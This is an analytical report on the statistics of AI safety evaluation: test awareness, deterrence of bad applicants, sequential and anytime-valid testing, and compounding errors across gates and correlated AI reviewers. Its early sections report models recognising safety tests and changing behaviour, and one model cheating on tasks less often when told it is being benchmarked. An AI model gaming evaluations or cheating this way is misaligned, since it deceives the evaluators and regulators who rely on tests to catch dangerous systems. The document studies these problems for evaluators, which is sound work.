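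If more than about 4% of dangerous models recognise the test and pass, a pass is no longer enough evidence for a regulator with an action threshold of 1% to release a model.

Adding tasks hardly helps. With 40 tasks and a cutoff of 9, a pass normally cuts the odds that a model is dangerous about 160-fold, but if half of the dangerous models recognise the test, it still cuts them less than twofold. No matter how long the test is, a pass can't cut the odds by more than a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of dangerous models that recognise the test. Kaur makes a similar point about combining different tests. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all its results depend on that strategy, so ten clean results from ten test suites may provide little more evidence than one.

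When half of the dangerous models recognise the test, a failure loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does. It still raises the odds of danger 11-fold, compared with 22-fold normally.

### How often models recognise tests

Published rates of test recognition are far above 4%, although none measures s directly. Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in November 2026 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The audit understates the danger if recognition made the model behave better, and overstates it if recognition made the model behave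 worse.

Forkast reports that Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on test awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost none to nearly the American level.

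These rates are hard to compare. Developers typically have another language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), and this method misses any recognition the model doesn't put into words. Astra remarked on being tested much more than its predecessor, but OpenAI also found it better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers can also measure recognition by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models on this task can depend on which model produced the real-use transcripts, and that a question that works well for one model can do little better than chance for another.

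An evaluator mainly needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which open-weight models behaved much the same when they said they recognised the test, and another in which saying so made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the largest effect, from a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task and a very obvious cue, so peralice calls it tentative. But Fable 5.2 had also cheated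 in only about 10% of attempts across a set of tasks built to offer such temptations, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and it still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Its low rate on the purpose-built tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

In OpenAI's newest results, by contrast, all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Test recognition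 can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed dangers, and an evaluator can't correct for it without comparing tests with real use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Declining is sensible if nobody can bound s, because a pass might cut the odds 19-fold or hardly at all.

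### When a bad applicant finds it worth applying

Economists have studied a related problem in drug approval, where a company may know more about its product than the regulator does. Suppose that a developer knows its model is dangerous and cares only about profit. Testing costs C, a pass brings a profit of B, and a dangerous model passes with probability m, the miss rate. The developer pays C whatever the result and earns B with probability m, so it applies whenever

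m × B > C.

To keep such developers away, the regulator has to hold the miss rate below C/B.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a $10 million drug trial that an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial is unchanged, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an 80% chance that an effective drug passes, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

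This complicates the Bayes threshold, which takes the base rate as given, because a more lenient cutoff can attract worse applicants and so raise the base rate. Bates and colleagues make this criticism of a Bayesian analysis that recommended approving between 1% and 30% of ineffective drugs, depending on the disease, without considering how companies would respond.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, uses the same inequality to explain why a regulator might limit one error rate before considering the other. Anyone can produce thousands of worthless proposals, so Tetenov treats the supply of bad applicants as almost unlimited. A regulator planning for the worst case can then do no better than to deter them all, and doesn't need to know the base rate or the relative harm of the two errors. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov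 puts the resulting limit at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, which implies that approval is worth nearly seven times the cost of the trial.

The limit has to be much stricter for very profitable products. Bates and colleagues assume that late-stage trials cost $50 million in total. If the American regulator requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval, so submitting one is profitable only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. That threshold falls to $10 billion if one strong trial is enough, and to about $1 billion under the loosest procedure they consider, which requires one success in two trials.

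If testing costs $10 million and a pass is worth $2 billion, the rule requires the hacking test to have a miss rate below 0.5%. With a cutoff of 5, a developer with a dangerous model can expect to earn $102 million from a $10 million test. A cutoff of 3 would deter that developer, but would also halt 32% of acceptable models. With 40 tasks and a cutoff of 8, the regulator could deter the developer while halting only 4% of acceptable models, provided that the longer test costs at least as much.

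Deterrence works only on developers who are nearly certain that their model is dangerous. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers applicants who are unsure, and shows that a regulator can learn something about their beliefs from their decision to apply. In this example the regulator learns very little, because with a cutoff of 3 on the 20-task test, applying is profitable for any developer who puts the chance of danger below 99.8%. The regulator therefore still has to weigh false alarms against missed dangers for everyone who applies. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) does this for drugs by choosing a threshold that balances both errors while allowing for its effect on who applies.

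### Who decides when to stop testing

Wald's statistician both paid for the evidence and made the decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits these roles between a company, which pays for research and always wants approval, and a regulator, who wants only good products approved. All results in the model are public.

A company that controls when research stops will continue until the evidence is just good enough for approval, and then apply. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, that approving a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as halting an acceptable one, and that research is free and instant. The company stops as soon as the probability of danger falls to the regulator's action threshold of about 1%. All 900 acceptable models get through, and so do about nine dangerous ones. Those nine do as much harm as halting all 900 acceptable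 models would have done, so the regulator gains nothing from the research, even though every published result is true. If the regulator instead commits in advance to a sufficiently strict standard, research continues until the truth is clear, and no dangerous model is approved and no acceptable one is halted.

Henry and Ottaviani find that this ranking largely reverses when research is expensive or delay is harmful. The regulator doesn't pay for the research or share the company's profit, so it demands too much evidence, and companies abandon good products. Letting the company decide can then be better for the two combined. A regulator that commits to a standard in advance should also choose a more lenient one than it would apply when deciding on the product, because otherwise the company gives up too early.

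Safety tests cost little compared with the profits from a successful frontier model, which favours control by the regulator, although the delay may be expensive. The case for company control also depends on all results being public. A developer that can keep bad results private has a further advantage, especially if it can retest until the model passes.

### Fees, liability and outside testing

A regulator can also deter bad applicants by making applications more expensive. In the $2 billion example, it could keep the cutoff at 5 and charge a fee of just over $92 million on top of the $10 million for testing. This would deter a developer that knew its model was dangerous, and the regulator would halt only 4.3% of acceptable models instead of 32%. However, a small developer with an acceptable model worth less than about $107 million would not apply either.

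A deposit that the developer loses only if the model fails would be gentler. It would have to be about $97 million, but a developer with an acceptable model would lose only $4 million on average. However, a deposit gives developers another reason to influence the test. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of tests at different prices, so that applicants reveal some of what they know by choosing one.

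Bates and colleagues would instead tie the limit on an applicant's earnings to the strength of its evidence. With a cutoff of 5 and no extra fee, a developer that knew its model was dangerous would gain nothing if passing allowed at most $196 million in profit. The regulator could raise that limit after further tests.

One advantage of liability is that developers of acceptable models pay nothing, at least if courts make no mistakes. To deter a bad applicant in the example, the expected penalty after a dangerous release must exceed about $1.8 billion. If there is only a 10% chance that harm occurs and a court traces it to the developer, the penalty itself must exceed about $18 billion. A developer that couldn't pay that much would not be deterred unless it had to post a bond or buy insurance priced according to the risk.

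None of these measures works well if models recognise the test. If half of dangerous models recognise it and always pass, a developer with a dangerous model expects to earn about $1.05 billion by applying, and the fee would have to rise tenfold or more to deter it. A stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because those models would still pass.

Independent testers can reduce some of the developer's influence by choosing the tasks and keeping them secret, but this doesn't stop the model from recognising them as tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that test awareness increasingly affects deception tests based only on a model's outputs, and that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internal workings. Observing real use is another way to avoid this problem. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs automated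 agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant does nothing in secret to affect the result. This is reasonable for a well-run drug trial, because a pill's effect doesn't depend on whether someone is measuring it. But an AI developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, which may raise the miss rate without anyone outside knowing. A regulator who doesn't know the miss rate can't calculate whether the test deters bad applicants.

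The developer may also know less than a drug company with a placebo. If its model recognised the developer's own tests too, and passed them for that reason, the developer can sincerely believe the model is acceptable. Fees and penalties can encourage such a developer to investigate further, but they can't deter it from applying for approval of a model it doesn't know is unacceptable.

The supply of worthless frontier models is also limited, because each one costs a great deal to train, and this weakens Tetenov's reason for ignoring the base rate. The deterrence rule also doesn't account for how much harm a missed danger does, because it assumes that bad applicants stay away. A regulator that applied Tetenov's average limit of 15% to the hacking test could use a cutoff of 6, which would miss one in eight of the dangerous models that developers submit by mistake.

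## When to stop testing and decide

An evaluator can usually run more tests before deciding whether to halt or release a model. Suppose a company uses the 20-task hacking test with a base rate of 10% and a cost ratio of 100, so it halts any model that solves four or more tasks. A model that solves exactly four has a 4.2% chance of being dangerous, so halting it has an expected cost of 0.96 false alarms. If the company instead runs 20 new tasks and releases the model only if it solves three or fewer, the expected cost falls to 0.19. The new tasks are therefore worth running if they and the delay together cost less than about three quarters as much as a false alarm.

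A model that solved 12 of the first 20 tasks has only about a one-in-70,000 chance of being acceptable, so Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds imply that testing it on the new tasks would be a waste. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists low expected information value among the reasons for a research programme to stop, and adds that cost, safety and lost opportunities matter as well as statistical certainty. While the tests continue, the company also has to either hold the model back, and risk withholding an acceptable one, or leave it running, and risk that it is dangerous.

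### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test gives a rule for when to stop. The tester starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after every task. If the ratio reaches an upper boundary, the verdict is "dangerous", and if it falls to a lower boundary, the verdict is "acceptable". Between the boundaries, the tester runs another task. Wald set the boundaries from the two error rates that the tester will accept:

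upper boundary = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

lower boundary = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate).

Every run that ends at the upper boundary has a likelihood ratio at least as high as the boundary, so such runs are at least that many times as common among dangerous models as among acceptable ones. For 99% of dangerous models and 5% of acceptable ones to end there, the boundary can be at most 99/5, or 19.8. The same reasoning puts the lower boundary at 1/95.

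In the hacking test, each solved task multiplies the ratio by 4 and each failed task multiplies it by two thirds. Three straight solved tasks bring the ratio to 64, which is enough for a verdict of danger. Eleven straight failures leave it just above 1/95, and a twelfth gives a verdict of acceptable. Reaching a verdict takes longer when the results are mixed.

| Tasks solved so far | "Dangerous" if the model has failed no more than | "Acceptable" once the model has failed |
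|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 |
| 1 | – | 15 |
| 2 | – | 19 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 | 9 | 29 |

Wald's test needs about 20 tasks on average to judge an acceptable model and between 11 and 12 to judge a dangerous one. An ordinary test with a fixed number of tasks needs 32 to meet the same two limits. Wald's test also makes fewer errors than the tester allowed, about 2.8% false alarms and 0.8% misses, because the last task usually pushes the ratio past the boundary, not exactly onto it. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average, whether the model is acceptable or dangerous. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the method to check whether an AI agent's success rate has dropped, a setting where every trial costs money.

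The saving is only an average, and about 11% of acceptable models need more than 32 tasks. The theorem also assumes that every model solves either 10% or 40% of tasks. A model that solves 23% is close to the worst case here, but Wald's test still reaches a verdict on it after about 31 tasks on average, although that verdict is little better than a coin toss. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem when it suggests that the test rarely caught on in medicine because it might never end if the truth lies between the two hypotheses.

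A tester can also set a maximum number of tasks and use the action threshold to decide about any model that reaches that maximum. With a base rate of 10%, the boundaries correspond to a 0.12% and a 69% chance of danger. A company with an action threshold of 1% would halt a model with a 5% chance of danger if it had to decide at once, but it keeps testing because another task takes little time or money. If tasks took more of either, the company should move both boundaries closer to 1%.

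### Looking too often

Testers often run an ordinary fixed-size test but check along the way and stop if the results look convincing. Each check is another opportunity for a misleading result to arise by chance, and stopping there prevents later data from correcting it. Lakens illustrates this in *Error control* with a simulated experiment in which there was no real effect. The result became significant at the 5% level after 83 participants in each group, then lost significance as more data came in.

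Testing the data at five equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, gives an overall false positive rate of about 14%. Five independent tests would give 23%, but each look reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. In Lakens (2014), *data peeking without p hacking*, three looks gave 10.7%. McPherson found in 1974 that ten give nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain eventually.

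The error that grows depends on which verdict ends the test. If a developer presumes a model dangerous and stops as soon as the data seem to clear it, the miss rate rises from 5% to 14%. If an auditor presumes it safe and stops at the first significant sign of danger, the false-alarm rate rises instead. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that stopping whenever an effect looked unlikely led to fewer false claims than planned, but also to far fewer real effects being detected. An auditor who stops looking for danger because early results show little sign of it will likewise miss more of it.

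### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical trials solve this problem with group-sequential designs, in which researchers decide beforehand how many times to look at the data and how strong the evidence must be at each look. Pocock's method uses the same significance level at every look, stricter than a single test would need. O'Brien and Fleming's method, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* defines it, requires very strong evidence at first and less as the data accumulate. The levels for five looks are as follows.

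| Look | Unadjusted | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's method suits a tester who wants to catch a badly behaved model quickly. O'Brien and Fleming's method needs a smaller sample if the test runs to the end. In the A/B testing study, using it with one interim look increased the maximum sample by no more than 3.8%.

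Early stopping causes two problems that neither method removes. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug rules across countries, warns that trials tend to stop early when their data are unusually extreme, so they exaggerate the effect. It adds that some adaptive trials provide less information about safety. A hacking test that stops after the model solves the first three tasks has both problems, because the results suggest a 100% success rate and the tester learns little about what else the model can do.

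*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to AI benchmarks, using results from 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points cut the cost of evaluation by 80%, and stopping when further examples barely improved precision cut it by 44%. The paper also describes a rule that fits safety decisions better, which is to stop once testers can be confident that the model's score is above or below a fixed threshold.

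That rule would save the most testing on models far from the threshold and the least on borderline ones, which are the hardest to judge. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient benchmarking methods, likewise notes that the savings depend on difficulty. Arviv and colleagues also assume that average scores roughly follow a bell curve. This is reasonable for benchmark accuracy but not for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, because most batches would contain no failures.

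### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Anytime-valid tests remove the need to plan the looks. They use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose an auditor bets against the hypothesis that a model is acceptable. The auditor starts with $1, multiplies it by 4 whenever the model solves a task, and keeps two thirds of it whenever the model fails. If the model is acceptable, the average multiplier is

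0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a lucky streak. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the auditor's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, the auditor could plan to stop on reaching $20 and expect to walk away with more than $1 from a fair game. An auditor who halts the model only at $20 or more therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they look or why they stop.

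This wealth is the likelihood ratio. As *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out, the test is Wald's without the lower boundary. The auditor can also clear models by placing a second bet, against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. Each failed task multiplies the second bet's wealth by 1.5, and each solved task multiplies it by 0.25. Declaring the model acceptable when this wealth reaches $100 keeps the miss rate to 1%, and that verdict again takes twelve straight failures.

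*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to auditors who choose each new case based on earlier results. The auditors looked for a weak spot, defined as a group of at least 5% of inputs on which the system scores below a set standard. One system, which extracted facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes, agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. With the standard at 83%, the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor that knew where the weak spot was needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it existed.

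Passing such an audit takes longer. Zhou and colleagues proved that, until the auditor has used a preset number of cases, no anytime-valid test can usefully conclude that the search will fail. Wald's test can clear a model after 12 tasks because it assumes the next task will be like the last, but an auditor who is still learning where to look may find the weak spot on the next attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weak spot, so how convincing a pass is depends on how well the auditor searched.

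A regulator could also use betting to check that a certified model hasn't changed. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and compared the toxicity of their answers with the originals'. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected nearly 80% of even the subtlest changes and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

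These methods are not always the fastest. When Schirmer and colleagues compared e-value monitors with a simple cutoff on mathematics problems, the cutoff flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, and the e-value monitors flagged them much later. One e-value monitor also exceeded its false-alarm limit at the two strictest settings on the weaker model. A likely reason is that it had to estimate the likelihood ratios from data, which can make the bets unfair, and Ville's inequality holds only for fair bets.

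### The value of waiting

Sometimes new evidence will arrive even if the developer runs no more tests, for example because outside researchers are studying similar models. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of such evidence is a reason to delay an irreversible decision. An ordinary comparison of expected costs assumes the decision must be made now or never, so it leaves out the value of being able to choose later with better information, which an irreversible decision eliminates.

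Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. Publishing brings a benefit of 1 if the model is acceptable and a harm of 50 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 1%, below the action threshold of about 2%, so publishing is better than halting the model permanently. Now suppose that a six-month delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, and that by the end of it everyone will know whether the model is dangerous.

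| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Halt for good | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | 0.49 |
| Wait six months and learn the answer | 0.89 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then publish | 0.39 |
| Sell access now, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous | 0.97 |

Waiting is better than publishing now unless the delay removes more than half of the benefit. Waiting can be worth it even if the answer is uncertain. If the developer learns only the result of the 20-task hacking test and uses a cutoff of 5, waiting is still worth 0.83.

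Delaying a release to gather more information doesn't help if that information comes only from use. The developer gives up the benefits of an earlier release and then faces the same decision as before. Some dangers come to light mainly through use, including forms of misuse that no tester thought of. A limited release that the developer can reverse may then be the only way to learn about them.

The last row assumes that a dangerous model would do only 4% of its total harm before the developer withdrew it. If it would do more than about a fifth, waiting is better. A model that could help someone release a pathogen might do all of its harm in those six months. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if patients die whom the model could have helped. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer whichever choice keeps more options open, which is not always a halt.

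### When the danger grows during testing

Wald's test assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Developers keep releasing more capable systems, though, and tests can fall behind. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this with a danger scale from 0 to 10. Their estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. Tests in the model never raise false alarms, so the estimate can only be too low. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that they have noticed a system crossing a threshold T by the time its true danger is y is

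1 − exp(−k(y − T)).

The estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level of danger. Bova and colleagues compared good tests (k = 2) with poor ones (k = 0.5), using a threshold of 5 and danger that rose by one unit per time step. The numbers are illustrative, and the lags are measured only in cases where the tests eventually detected the crossing.

| Tests | Average lag | Chance of never noticing |
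|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 0.5 steps | almost none |
| Poor throughout | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| Good up to level 6, then almost none | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| Poor up to level 6, then almost none | 1.27 steps | 40% |

When coverage stops at level 6, the poor tests seem to detect danger faster, but only because they no longer catch the late cases. If the threshold lies where there are almost no tests, even a developer with good tests elsewhere has a more than 80% chance of never noticing that it has been crossed. If nearly all the tests are above level 6, the estimate stays far too low until the threshold has passed, so there is no advance warning. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it. They expect competition to discourage this, because developers in a hurry cut spending on new tests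 just as systems outgrow the old ones.

A developer can allow for the lag by acting before its tests show that a system has reached the threshold. With good tests, acting on any reading above 3.5 gives a 95% chance of raising the alarm by the time the true level reaches 5. With poor tests, the chance is only 92% even if the developer acts on the first sign of danger. Acting early would also halt some systems that are still below the threshold. These false alarms become more common as the tests get worse, because worse tests need a wider margin.

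## How errors accumulate over stages, reviewers and releases

A developer usually judges a model more than once. It may test the model during training, before its own staff use it, before a limited release and before general release. Each of these points is a gate, which the model may pass only after a review. If every gate can halt the model, adding gates makes it more likely that an acceptable model is halted, because false alarms add up, and less likely that a dangerous model gets through, because the miss rates multiply.

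Suppose each gate wrongly halts 5% of the acceptable models that reach it and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. With n gates that err independently,

overall false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.95^n, and overall miss rate = 0.1^n.

The last column of this table shows what happens if all the gates miss the same dangerous models.

| Gates | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, independent gates | Miss rate, one shared blind spot |
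|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | one in ten billion | 10% |

If all the gates share the same blind spot, every gate after the first adds false alarms without catching any more dangerous models. Even a partly shared blind spot greatly raises the miss rate. Suppose each of three gates misses 10% of dangerous models. If half of each gate's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 5% of dangerous models get past all three gates, compared with 0.1% if all the misses were independent. A model that recognises when it is being tested could create such a blind spot.

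Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this point about "defence in depth", the practice of stacking several imperfect safeguards. They assessed seven safety techniques against seven general ways such techniques can fail. The three techniques easiest to add to current training methods share almost all their weaknesses, and six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. They reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory.

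Separate pass-or-fail gates also discard useful evidence. Suppose a developer gives the 20-task hacking test at two gates, with new tasks each time, and halts any model that solves 5 or more at either gate. This halts 8.4% of acceptable models and misses 0.26% of dangerous ones. If the developer instead adds the two scores and halts any model that solves 8 or more of the 40 tasks, it halts only 4.2% of acceptable models and misses 0.21% of dangerous ones. A model that solves four tasks each time passes both gates, but the combined rule would halt it. Reviewers at a later gate should therefore see the earlier scores as well as the verdicts.

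### Reviewers who vote

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who make mistakes when they judge projects. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must accept a project, while in a polyarchy one acceptance is enough, as when an inventor takes a rejected idea to a second firm. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability p, a two-reviewer hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a two-reviewer polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so the better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. With the error rates above and a base rate of 10%, a two-reviewer hierarchy is better whenever a missed danger is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

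Even if a single company is a hierarchy, the AI industry is closer to a polyarchy, because a capability becomes available once any developer releases it. If five developers have equally dangerous models and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the danger, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will miss it and release its model.

Committees lie between the two extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended this work to reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes. In the simplest version of their model, each reviewer's judgement depends partly on a factor common to all reviewers and partly on chance. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share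 of the variation due to the common factor.

The next table applies this model to three reviewers, each with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Approvals needed for release | Miss rate, ρ = 0 | False-alarm rate, ρ = 0 | Miss rate, ρ = 0.6 | False-alarm rate, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| One | 27.1% | 0.01% | 20.5% | 0.8% |

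Correlation between reviewers weakens whichever protection a rule offers. When reviewers are correlated, a rule that requires unanimous approval misses over 20 times as many dangerous models as it would with independent reviewers. Unanimity is still better than majority voting when missed dangers are bad enough relative to false alarms, and correlation lowers that threshold. At a base rate of 10%, a missed danger must be more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm for unanimity to be better if the reviewers are independent, and more than about 14 times as bad if ρ is 0.6.

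A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for AI reviewers. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, each of which judged 1,557 items four times. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, all with known correct verdicts. The average latent correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. The median between repeated answers from the same model was 1.00, so asking one model three times is hardly better than asking it once.

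More reviewers can't remove a shared error. Under majority voting, as the committee grows, its error rate approaches

Φ(z(error rate of one reviewer) / √ρ),

where Φ and z are the bell-curve functions used to calculate d′. At a ρ of 0.6, if each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous models, the committee's miss rate falls towards 4.9% as it grows, but never below that.

Li and Hai used half of the items to choose how many approvals each committee should require, and the other half to measure the losses from its errors. Choosing the number based on the loss from each type of error, while treating reviewers as independent, reduced losses by about 13% compared with majority voting. Accounting for correlation between reviewers brought the reduction to about 16% and changed the chosen number in 41% of cases. Most of the reduction therefore came from abandoning majority voting when the two types of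 error cause different losses, which does not require estimating the correlations.

The tasks were much more ordinary than judging whether a model is dangerous, and the costs were fairly balanced. Li and Hai multiplied the cost ratio by the odds that an item was bad, and tried values of this product up to 4. For Kaur's regulator, with a cost ratio of 100 and a base rate of 10%, the product would be 11.

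Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula for test prompts that are too alike, their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

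Using AI reviewers from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among the more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A developer should measure how often its reviewers miss the same dangerous systems before it counts their approvals as separate evidence.

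### Retesting until a pass

When a model fails a gate, its developer will usually patch it and test it again. This is sensible if the patch removes the danger, but otherwise it gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. Repeated testing turns the gate into a polyarchy, in which one acceptance is enough. A dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing each independent test has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of passing at least one of five.

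Almost every acceptable model also passes within five tries, so knowing only that a model eventually passed cuts the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of 2.4, compared with 9.5 if the developer had only one try. The full record can raise those odds instead. If the patches made no real difference, four failures followed by a pass are about 11,000 times as probable for a dangerous model as for an acceptable one. A regulator therefore needs to see the failures, along with evidence that the patches did more than fix the tested examples.

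Choosing among many versions of a model causes the same problem. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer with 100 possible upgrades, all slightly worse than the release standard allowed. When the developer released any version that passed a test with a 5% miss rate, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the limit among the 100 versions, so that each was tested at 0.05%, cut this to 3.0%. Zhang and colleagues also treat every repair after a failed test as a new attempt, which needs fresh test data or a plan made in advance. The old model stays in use until a new one passes.

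If a model must pass every test, the developer doesn't have to divide the 5% limit among the tests. A model that is harmful in one area has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that area, however many other tests there are. But this works only if passing requires evidence of safety. In another simulation with 32 areas, a slightly harmful version of the model passed 99.7% of the time when only statistically significant harm blocked release, and 2.6% of the time when release required evidence of acceptable performance in every area. The stricter rule also causes more false alarms. With real image classifiers and only 35 to 37 test examples per category, it rejected every proposed upgrade, including some that were more accurate on average.

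### Many releases and error budgets

A developer that tests each model only once still accumulates risk. If 10% of its models are dangerous and it misses 10% of those, each new model has a 1% chance of being a missed danger. Over 50 models, the expected number of missed dangers is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, if the misses are independent. If they have a common cause, the expected number is the same, but the chance of at least one is lower and several are more likely to occur together.

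Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. Standards can also slip gradually. If each new model is allowed to refuse 2% fewer harmful requests than the one before, ten upgrades could remove nearly a fifth of the refusals. Comparing every new model with a fixed reference prevents this.

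An error budget limits the total risk and divides that limit among the sources of risk. *CENTRY* (2026), for example, divides the risk allowed for one AI system among its data, hardware and model. A developer can divide a budget among gates or releases in the same way. The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within the limit even if the errors are correlated.

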